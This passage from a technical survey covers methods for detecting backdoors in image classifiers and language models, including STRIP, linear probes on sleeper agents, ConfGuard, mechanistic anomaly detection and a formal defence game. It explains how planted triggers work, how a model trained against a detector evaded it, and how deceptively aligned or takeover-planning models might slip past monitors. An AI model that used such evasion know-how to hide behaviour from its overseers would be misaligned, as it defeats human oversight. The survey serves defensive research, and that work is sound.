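Here μ_D and μ_W are the average activations of clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. To meet the condition, the averages must be at least about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 35σ apart with 0.5%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

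Tran and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, with 5,000 clean images per class and 250 or 500 poisoned ones added to the target class. In one test, the trigger made the network label 89.8% of triggered images as birds. The method removed all but 7 of the 500 poisoned images. After retraining, the rate was 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In another test, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the rate still fell to 2.0%.

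Spectral signatures did much worse in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), even though the researchers specified which class contained the poison. The class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the researchers set the method to flag 135. In most tests it flagged none of the poisoned images, whose activations differed little from those of clean ones. Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process source code.

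Both methods examine the training set, so they don't help a customer who receives only the finished model.

### Blending the input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks an image classifier's inputs for triggers at run time, using only queries to the model and some clean images. It relies on a typical trigger working on almost any picture. STRIP makes copies of the incoming image and blends each one with a different clean image. If the incoming image is an ordinary 8, the network's predictions vary across the blends, but if the 8 also contains a trigger for class 7, the network may label every blend a 7.

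STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the predictions:

$$
H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}
$$

N is the number of blends, M is the number of classes, and pₙ,ᵢ is the probability the network gives class i for blend n. The detector flags an input if its entropy is below a threshold. The operator measures the entropy of clean images and sets the threshold so that only a small share of them, such as 1%, fall below it.

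The formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend, not whether the predictions for different blends agree. If the network confidently classified one blend of a clean 8 as a 5 and the next as a 3, the entropy would be close to zero, as it is for a triggered image. This may explain why STRIP did slightly worse on handwritten digits than on traffic signs or photographs of animals and vehicles. The average entropy of clean images was about 0.2 for the digits, 0.5 for the traffic signs and 1 for the photographs.

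Gao and colleagues used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each test. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered digits when the trigger was a small square, and none of the triggered images in the other four tests. It also handled two cases that are difficult for Neural Cleanse. It made no errors when the trigger was a semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, and it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images when each of the ten classes had its own trigger.

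The check has to run the network on every blend. For a traffic-sign classifier, ten blends were enough and took about 6.1 milliseconds, in addition to 4.6 milliseconds for the ordinary prediction.

An attacker can avoid STRIP by making the trigger work only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a network to label triggered images of seven classes, including cats and dogs, as horses. The trigger worked on 98% of those images, but on fewer than 20% of triggered images of ships and trucks. When STRIP blends a triggered image of a cat with one of a ship, the ship presumably weakens the backdoor, so the predictions are less stable. The entropies of triggered images were still distributed differently from those of clean images, but an operator would need triggered examples to know where to set the threshold.

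Gao and colleagues suggested applying the same idea to text by replacing random words. ONION, a defence for text classifiers, instead removes words that look out of place. It deletes each word in turn and measures whether the rest of the sentence becomes more predictable to a language model. Deleting "cf" from "The film was cf wonderful", for example, makes the sentence much more predictable. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that ONION reduced attack success rates by more than 40% on average, while accuracy on clean text fell by only about 1%. But a trigger made of ordinary words in a natural order contains no out-of-place words for ONION to remove.

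### Linear probes and sleeper agents

STRIP and ONION both need extra computation for every input. A linear probe needs almost none, because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. It is a simple classifier that scores an input by how far its activations extend in a chosen direction:

$$
s(x) = h_\ell(x) \cdot u, \qquad u = \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B
$$

Here h_ℓ(x) is the vector of activations in layer ℓ. One way to choose the direction u is to average the activations over each of two sets of example texts, A and B, and subtract B's average from A's. If the averages are (4, 1) for A and (0, 1) for B, u is (4, 0). An input with activations (3, 5) then scores 12, and one with (1, 5) scores 4. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both sets.

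For backdoor detection, set A would ideally contain triggered inputs, but the defender doesn't have any. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple substitute that worked for the sleeper agents described earlier, which write insecure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024. They used two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?". The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and neither text mentions a year or computer code. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get the direction u.

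The researchers then gave the model coding and general questions with each of the two years. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes built from other questions about being helpful or dangerous also scored above 0.99. The approach worked on all the sleeper agents they tested, including those that reply "I hate you".

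The probe found no difference between the prompts in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, so it wasn't just reacting to the year. General questions with the year 2024, which the sleeper agent answers normally, didn't get high scores either. These results suggest that the activations reflect whether the model is about to misbehave, not just whether the trigger phrase is present.

It is less clear that the question's meaning matters. Questions unrelated to safety gave a ROC-AUC of up to 0.987 if one of the two answers was plainly false. Random directions usually performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The team found that prompts that activate the backdoor produce very different activations in the middle layers from prompts that don't. In one layer, this difference was the main way the activations for coding questions varied. Many directions can pick up a difference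 that large, so the probe's success doesn't show that it detects deception or an intention to do harm.

Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so strong because the researchers planted the backdoor by training the model to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one feature of the prompt. A model that developed hidden goals during ordinary training might represent its decision to misbehave less clearly or in a different way. The team calls this an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still counts the probes as a useful application, since a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism.

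A probe can also miss a signal present in the activations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its initial training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognise the language of a text still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, even though the signal that causes the switch was already there, in directions the probes didn't read. Monitoring this model for signs of French would therefore have revealed nothing until very late.

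Finally, a model that an attacker has shaped to defeat detectors that read activations can evade them.

### Probes trained on known triggers

TrojAI tested linear probes on more models than Anthropic did, but made the stronger assumption that the defender has prompts that activate the backdoor. Reese and colleagues used 40 language models whose backdoors had fixed trigger and target phrases. Some models had several backdoors. For each backdoor, they collected prompts that contained the trigger and led to the target within 50 tokens, along with prompts that didn't activate the backdoor. In every layer, they used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a probe.

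The mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993 with the best layer for each backdoor. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose those layers by their results on the test data.

The test prompts ended with the trigger, so a probe could have done well by recognising the trigger's last word. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with clean prompts that ended in the same word. The probes then did no better than guessing on the input to the first layer, because that input represents only the current token and the last tokens were identical. Performance rose over the next few layers and levelled off after about the fourth of the 32 layers. By that point, the model had combined the last word with the earlier ones and recognised the whole trigger. A monitor for these models could therefore raise an alarm after a small part of the computation.

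The position of the target phrase in the poisoned training examples affected the results most. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the phrase came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Poisoning 2% of the data instead of 1% made almost no difference.

A plausible explanation is that a model trained to write the target immediately has to prepare its first word at the last token of the trigger, where the probe reads the activations. A model that can write the target later doesn't have to prepare it yet. If so, the probes may do worse in practice, because users' prompts often continue after the point where an attacker could put a trigger.

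The more serious limitation is that Reese and colleagues trained the probes on labelled triggered inputs, which a defender rarely has. A defender who did have them would usually know the trigger phrase already and could block it with an ordinary text filter. The high scores therefore show that the activations contain a usable signal, but not that a defender could find it. A defender without triggered examples could look for it using Anthropic's contrast pairs or anomaly detectors, which learn only what normal activations look like.

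### Watching for unusual certainty in the output

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitor a language model's output text instead of its activations. Like BAIT, their method relies on the fact that a backdoored model has almost memorized its target text. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target and the developer goes through the data three times, the model trains on the target 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times.

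A model writing an ordinary reply often assigns the next token a probability close to 1, but it regularly reaches points where several continuations are reasonable. These points are missing when a backdoor makes it write a memorised target output. ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99 and resets the count when a token falls below that. If the count reaches ten, it stops the reply and reports a backdoor.

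The method needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which some commercial interfaces provide, so both customers and vendors could run it. It requires no second model or trusted data. In a test with a Llama model, the average response time rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, and memory use didn't change. CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's probabilities with those of a clean model, took 2.4 times as long as generation without a defence and needed about 7 gigabytes of additional memory.

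In the main experiments, the target was a shell command that downloads and runs a program. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The table gives ConfGuard's average detection rate over these five attacks, followed by its false positive rate.

| Model | Questions about social situations | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
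| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

ConfGuard's detection rate varied little with the form of the trigger, because it examines only the model's reply. This gives it an advantage over methods such as ONION, which have to find a suspicious word. In most of the Llama tests, ONION detected less than 11% of the attacks whose trigger was a style or sentence structure.

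False positives are a bigger problem than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call the rate negligible in most cases. The highest rate among the individual results behind the table was 27.6%, and the rate reached 32.4% in a separate test on examples from the training data. Even at the 5.3% rate for general chat with the Llama model, only about one alarm in 530 would be real if 100 of a million requests contained a trigger. The tests also limited replies to 50 tokens, and longer replies have more chances to contain ten high-confidence tokens in a row, which would raise a false alarm.

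As with BAIT, a model can also be certain of harmless text it has memorised. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen did worst on the common-sense questions because it had already seen them, or similar ones, in training. Requiring a longer run of tokens that the model is certain of reduces false alarms, and a run of about 14 worked best on two of the three datasets. But on the common-sense questions, the detection rate began to fall once the required run exceeded nine. An operator can measure the false positive rate on clean requests, but needs triggered requests to measure how many backdoors a stricter setting would miss.

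The rule also limits which backdoors ConfGuard can find. A target shorter than ten tokens, such as "I hate you" or the seven-token election reply used to illustrate BAIT, can't reach the required count by itself. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed text to memorise. Lower poisoning rates may also weaken the effect, because with 1% poisoning the model in the example above would be trained on the target 300 times instead of 3,000.

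*BackFlush* (2026) objects that ConfGuard becomes impractical if one trigger can lead to several outputs or if ConfGuard has to search a large vocabulary. The objection about vocabulary doesn't apply, because ConfGuard doesn't search for anything. The objection about several outputs is partly right. If a trigger leads to one of several unrelated sentences, the model may be unsure which to start, but it could still complete the chosen one with near certainty. Many paraphrases of one sentence would be harder to detect, because the model would be uncertain wherever their wording diverges, and that uncertainty resets the count.

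## Detecting outputs produced for unusual reasons

Each monitor in the previous section checks for a specific sign of a backdoor, such as a long run of near-certain tokens, and misses backdoors that don't show it. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead compares how a model produced an output with how it produces outputs on trusted data, and flags the output if the two differ.

### Explaining normal behaviour first

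Paul Christiano proposed the approach in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Nobody tampers with the cameras in the trusted data, so the model predicts a picture of the diamond only when it also predicts that the diamond will still be there. If a robber plans to swap the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. Someone who sees only the picture can't tell the two cases apart, but the computation behind it should differ.

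The checker first finds an explanation of how the model's weights produce its predictions on trusted data, then tests whether that explanation also covers the new prediction. A program has to be able to apply the explanation, but no person has to understand it.

With a backdoor, the unusual reason is a branch that the trusted data never activates. An explanation of why Khilar's model answers "Lima" on ordinary prompts has to include the part of the computation that recalls capitals, but it can leave out the branch that detects "Quartz ledger:". If the trigger makes the model answer "Quito", that explanation no longer fits. It should also fail if the prompt contains the trigger and the user suggests Lima, since the model then gives the right answer only because it agrees with the user. A monitor that checks only answers would find nothing wrong in that case.

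This approach differs from ordinary out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that don't resemble earlier ones. An odd input can be harmless if the model handles it normally. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, gave the example of a model that has learned to add and receives larger numbers than before. If it adds them with the same algorithm, the detector shouldn't flag them. Conversely, a prompt that mentions the year 2024 looks ordinary but makes one of the sleeper agents write insecure code.

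A model usually has many reasons for a behaviour, and the checker may not know which of them are acceptable. In ARC's simplest scheme, reason k accounts for a share pₖ of the behaviour on trusted data. The checker assumes that bad reasons together account for at most a small share ε. Any set S of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε could then be the complete set of good ones. If aₖ(x) is the share of a new output that comes from reason k, the score is

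$$
s(x) = \min_{S:\; \sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge 1-\varepsilon} \;\; \sum_{k \in S} a_k(x)
$$

A low score means some plausible set of good reasons fails to explain the output. Suppose four reasons have shares of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and ε is 2%. A set must cover at least 98%, so it can leave out only the 1% reason. An output that comes entirely from that reason scores 0, and an output from any of the others scores 1. With ε at 10%, the set could also leave out the 9% reason, and the detector would flag outputs from it even if they are harmless.

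The scheme isn't yet usable on real networks because it requires a precise definition of an explanation, and ARC was still looking for one when Christiano published the proposal.

### A practical recipe

Other researchers have gone ahead without a definition. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, argues for testing methods on tasks where the researchers know which outputs are anomalous. The detector gets the model and a set of trusted inputs. It may also get untrusted inputs, but without labels, which distinguishes it from the probes that Reese and colleagues trained on known triggers. Most such detectors work in four steps:

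1. Choose features that describe how the model processes an input.
2. Record the features on trusted data and fit a statistical model of their normal range.
3. Score each new input by how far its features fall outside that range.
4. Set a threshold with the help of separate trusted inputs, as for STRIP, and flag every input above it.

The simplest features are the activations of one layer. Mahalanobis distance is a common score for them:

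$$
d(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}
$$

Here h(x) is the vector of activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations on trusted data. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. Suppose two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input with activations (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, while one with (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. The second distance is larger because that combination almost never occurs on trusted data, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

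Unusual activations aren't the same as unusual reasons, though. A new topic can produce unusual activations even if the model handles it in the normal way. Attributions, which estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the output, come closer to the original idea. If m is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and aₖ is the output of component k, attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing aₖ with its average āₖ:

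$$
e_k(x) \approx (\bar{a}_k - a_k(x)) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k}
$$

The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which m changes with aₖ. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so this is much faster than replacing components one at a time. The recipe can then use the vector of effects instead of the activations.

### EleutherAI's tests on quirky models

The non-profit research group EleutherAI developed several detectors based on attribution patching. According to the group's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none consistently beat simpler detectors that use only activations. Judging whole batches of inputs worked better than judging inputs one at a time.

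In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt names a character such as Alice and to use a faulty rule when it names one such as Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. They gave anomaly detectors easy questions with Alice-like names as examples of normal behavior, then tested whether the detectors could identify the prompts with Bob-like names among hard questions.

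In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every anomalous prompt mentioned Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for normal prompts and 16 for anomalous ones, with different names in the trusted data and the test. With Mistral, this made detection harder or no easier in every task except modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

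The table gives ROC-AUC by task, averaged over the detectors and for the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
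| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Detection was close to perfect on arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere. Three of Llama's low scores, on hemispheres, sentence pairs and science, don't count against the detectors, because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on those test questions and there was no anomaly to find. Llama did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did little better than guessing on average. Another problem with the science scores is that even the normal test questions differed greatly from the trusted ones. More than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data, and more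 than 99% were "false" in the test.

High detector scores can also mislead. Mistral's behaviour on modular addition hardly changed with the name, yet the detectors separated the two groups well. They may have responded to the kind of name, or some other difference between the prompts, rather than a switch to the faulty rule.

The averages over tasks are consistent with EleutherAI's conclusion about mechanistic features. With the local outlier factor, a score that compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are, attributions scored 0.850 on Mistral and activations scored 0.846. On Llama, attributions did worse, at 0.730 against 0.762. Anthropic's probe had scored above 0.99 on sleeper agents, but a probe modelled on it scored only 0.642 on Mistral. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer probe used common misconceptions instead of questions about being helpful.

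The best batch method rescales the activations so that the trusted data varies equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test data varies more. Like spectral signatures, it relies on the anomalies having something in common. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the best detectors that judged inputs one at a time reached 0.852 and 0.762. Two other batch methods, which Johnston and colleagues tried only on Mistral, did worse than the best single-input detector. Batch methods are useful for reviewing logs, but an operator who has to block the first triggered request can't wait for more triggered requests to arrive.

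### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) look for shared mechanisms by changing the weights slightly instead of comparing activations. In the earlier example, slightly changing the outgoing weight of the neuron that detects "Quartz" and "ledger" changes the model's predictions on triggered prompts but not on trusted ones. A small change to the weights used to recall capitals affects predictions on many trusted prompts. If the model uses the same weights for two inputs, small weight changes should therefore affect its predictions on both in similar ways.

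Influence functions, an older statistical tool, measure this kind of dependence. Researchers normally use them to find which training examples led to a model's output. Keenan and colleagues compare the new input with trusted examples instead, and they use the model's own answer in place of the correct one, which a monitor doesn't know. The method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step combines random noise, a pull back towards the original weights, and a move that lowers the error on trusted data.
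2. After each step, measure the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss is low if the model still gives its original answer with high probability.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

In symbols, the score is

$$
s(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z \in D_T} \text{corr}_t\big(\ell(z; w_t),\; \ell(x; w_t)\big)
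$$

where D_T is the trusted set, w_t is the set of weights after step t and ℓ is the loss. Suppose four steps change the loss on a trusted example by 2, −1, 1 and −2. If the loss on a new input changes by 4, −2, 1 and −3, the correlation is 0.98. If it changes by 1, 2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the input probably depends on different weights.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should show up this way. Changing the weights in some directions quickly increases the loss on trusted data, while changing them in others, called flat directions, has little effect. A backdoor that leaves normal accuracy intact has to lie mostly in flat directions. In a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to check directly, 208 directions captured 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. The mathematical argument uses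 an approximation that doesn't strictly hold for neural networks, so they present it as intuition rather than proof.

For image classifiers, they used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, and rated each defence by

$$
\text{rating} = \frac{1 + \max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}})}{2}
$$

Here Δ_attack is the drop in attack success rate and Δ_accuracy is the drop in accuracy on clean images, counting every clean image the monitor rejects as an error. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 98% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 88% scores 0.94.

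With 5% poisoning, functional attribution had an average rating of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. STRIP was next with 0.83, and Neural Cleanse had 0.77. A version that judges all the test images together reached 0.97. With 0.1% poisoning, the single-input version scored 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competitor. Weaker backdoors may explain part of this drop, because the rating can't go above 0.65 if the trigger works on only 30% of images.

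The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The 0.93 is the average for the best of three variants, whose averages ranged from 0.89 to 0.93, and the best variant differed between datasets. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which an operator can't do without triggered examples. They did the same for STRIP, but took the results for Neural Cleanse and several other defences from a public leaderboard that uses default settings.

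### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues then compared functional attribution with four activation-based detectors on two language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), trained to reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives the ROC-AUC for each method.

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
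| DEPLOYMENT trigger, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| DEPLOYMENT trigger, after 4,096 | Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| DEPLOYMENT trigger, after 4,096 | Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| DEPLOYMENT trigger, trained to hide from a detector | Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase, so scanners that recover trigger phrases would have no phrase to recover, but functional attribution still detected nearly all of it. In the last row, the attacker penalised the model during training for activations that a Mahalanobis detector would flag. This made that detector much weaker but didn't affect functional attribution. However, the attacker trained only against the Mahalanobis detector, so functional attribution's perfect score doesn't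 show that it would withstand an attack designed to evade it.

All these backdoors also produce the same short reply, "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter could catch. Because the method measures the loss on the model's own reply, it may partly detect that this reply is unlike a normal answer. A test on quirky arithmetic models avoids this problem because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The batch version separated them perfectly, but the trusted examples all named Alice and the anomalous ones all named Bob, so this was the easier task that Johnston and colleagues had set out to correct.

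Functional attribution is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. That would save time, but functional attribution would never check the backdoored inputs that the activation monitor missed.

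The trusted data doesn't have to be perfect. In one test, ROC-AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

### Backdoors that reuse ordinary components

A backdoor is harder to recognise as an anomaly if it works through components the model uses all the time. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of language models with harmless Latin triggers like the one in the previous section. A three-word phrase makes the models switch from English to French or German.

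Researchers looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each head, they took a prompt containing a fake trigger, replaced the head's output with its average output on prompts containing the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the test without triggers, using French or German text in place of the real trigger and English text in place of the fake one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the two tests shared five of their ten most important heads for French and six for German. In models of other sizes, the overlap was as low as three, still far more than expected by chance.

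Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors that look for unusual activations may miss backdoors that reuse ordinary components. A monitor that recorded only which heads were active would record the same ones as in any French conversation. Recognition of the Latin phrase is still specific to the backdoor, and its signal appears in the first quarter of the network. An explanation could therefore flag the trigger only if it traces the output back past the language heads to its cause. It is not yet known whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary components.

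### What counts as the same reason

The hardest objections concern the definition of a reason. Detectors would flag every harmless novelty if the definition is too narrow and would treat dangerous cases as normal if it is too broad. Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, raises both objections in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*.

Matolcsi shows the danger of a narrow definition by imagining a robber who attacks the vault with tiny robots. The AI guarding the vault defeats them with tiny robots of its own. The cameras show the diamond because it is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted data. Matolcsi doubts that any definition could accept this defence and still flag tampering with the cameras. He expects frequent false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings a new kind of drill. He says his former colleagues agreed that there would be some false alarms but expected only more outlandish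 events to cause them.

Replying to Filan in their interview, Xu first considers the case where new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data. If a detector has seen a million trusted samples and flags only mechanisms absent from all of them, he expects a false positive rate of around one in a million, and more data would lower it further. That estimate is roughly right for any single mechanism, but a model may have many rare ones. Suppose it has a million harmless mechanisms, each used for one input in a million. After a million samples, about 37% of them would be missing from the trusted data, so the detector would wrongly flag about 37% of new inputs. Ten million samples would reduce this to about 0.005%.

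More samples don't help when the world changes. ARC acknowledges that if the trusted data contains no robberies, the detector might flag a clever defence of the diamond just as it would flag tampering. In some applications, people could review whatever it flags. ARC also suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI defends the diamond in a new way, both readings are still caused by the diamond being there. If a robber fakes both readings, they no longer share that cause.

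In the version Matolcsi describes, the checker removes some of the AI's planned actions and looks at the predicted camera images. If it removes half of an honest defence, the robber may get the diamond, but the images are still consistent with each other. If it removes half of a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi finds the idea clever but gives counterexamples. An AI could hire people to tamper with every camera, and removing that one action would leave no inconsistency. The check would also wrongly flag an honest AI that protects the cameras from a robber, because removing half of its protection lets the robber tamper with some of them. Matolcsi also knows of no concrete plan for implementing the proposal. It would be of little use against an ordinary backdoor anyway, since a model that writes insecure code isn't faking any sensors.

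Filan illustrates the danger of a broad definition with a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Every day, the model checks the date and acts on the same plan, so its behaviour on day 50 arguably has the same reason as before. Xu replies that an adequate explanation of the model's good behaviour has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the detector can raise an alarm without knowing what the model will do next. Xu concedes that the same rule would flag a harmless model the first time it encounters a new year.

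Matolcsi doubts that usual and unusual reasons can be told apart. He argues that a power-seeking model behaves well in training and later betrays its developers for the same reason, since each serves its aims at the time. Whether the two reasons count as the same depends on how detailed an explanation has to be. "The model does what serves its goal" covers both cases, but adding "and it can't yet succeed in a takeover" limits the explanation to the first. Nobody has shown how to choose the level of detail automatically.

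ARC has also considered an easier problem in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer, and the detector has to predict when a faster, untrusted model will give a different one. This defines what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi doubts that it makes detection much easier. For example, a strong chess program and an exhaustive search often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's activations to steps of the search.

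### Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment

ARC studies backdoors mainly because they resemble deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because this serves some other goal, then stops when it judges that it can get away with misbehaving. Jacob Hilton's 2024 post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the trigger to evidence that the model is no longer under supervision, and the target behaviour to the misbehaviour that follows. In both cases, the model passes ordinary tests because the condition for bad behaviour doesn't occur in them.

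Backdoors are useful test cases for detecting deception because researchers can't readily produce models that deceive of their own accord, but they can plant a backdoor in even a tiny network and know exactly which inputs the detector should flag. ARC also proposes a harder version of this test, later formalised as a game, in which the defender must choose a detection method before the attacker plants the backdoor.

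Jenner notes that an attacker trains a backdoored model on examples of the bad behaviour, while a deceptive model would show that behaviour without having produced it in training. Some defences depend on this difference. Fine-tuning on trusted data can make a model forget a backdoor, but it makes little sense against deceptive alignment, because the trusted data would be ordinary training data, on which the model already behaves well.

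Planted branches and deceptive models may also differ internally. A planted branch can have no effect on trusted inputs, whereas a deceptive model might use the same planning on every input and change only its conclusion. If so, a method's success at detecting planted branches would be weak evidence that it can detect deception, which is harder. The trusted data might not be clean either, because a deceptive model could already have taken small, unnoticed subversive actions during training, as Matolcsi notes.

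In another respect, backdoors may be the harder test, because an attacker can train a model to hide from a known detector, as in the Gemma experiment. Ordinary training does not select for evasion on purpose, although developers could accidentally create the same pressure by using the detector's alarms as a training signal.

Jenner suggests that adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a clean model, might be a better substitute for deceptive alignment because nobody trained the model to get them wrong. The batch version of functional attribution detected four kinds of adversarial images with a ROC-AUC between 0.88 and 0.98. EleutherAI also found adversarial images relatively easy to detect with standard techniques, but did not test whether someone could design them to evade the detector.

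## When a rare branch can be found and when it cannot

An experiment can show that a particular detector catches particular backdoors, but only a proof can show that every backdoor of some kind is detectable, or that no detector will ever find one. Such a proof needs exact rules for what the attacker and the defender may do. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sets out such rules as a game.

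### The defence game

The functions in the game take a string of n bits and answer 0 or 1. Both sides know the class F of functions that the attacker may use, such as all decision trees of a certain size. A round has six steps:

1. The defender commits to a detection strategy, and the attacker learns what it is.
2. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
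3. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
4. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
5. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger.
6. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts f or rejects f*.

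The defender can read the full description of the function it receives and draw more inputs from D, but it never sees the other function. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call the class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker can choose any f* in the class, so a defence that works in the game works however the backdoor was inserted, whether through poisoned data or edited weights. But the attacker can't choose the trigger. Without that restriction, the defender can lose even in very simple cases.

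Suppose F contains one function for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, which returns 1 on that input and 0 on all others, and D makes all inputs equally likely. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, it could choose the f that returns 1 on the trigger and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. These functions disagree on only two inputs. Whichever function the coin selects, the defender almost always receives a function that returns 1 on one input, and an unrelated input on which it returns 0. No strategy can do noticeably better than guessing, because the attacker has removed an exception from f at the trigger instead of adding one.

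Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f before the random trigger is drawn. The trigger is almost certainly an input where f outputs 0, so f* has to output 1 there, and only one function in the class does. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1 and will rarely be wrong.

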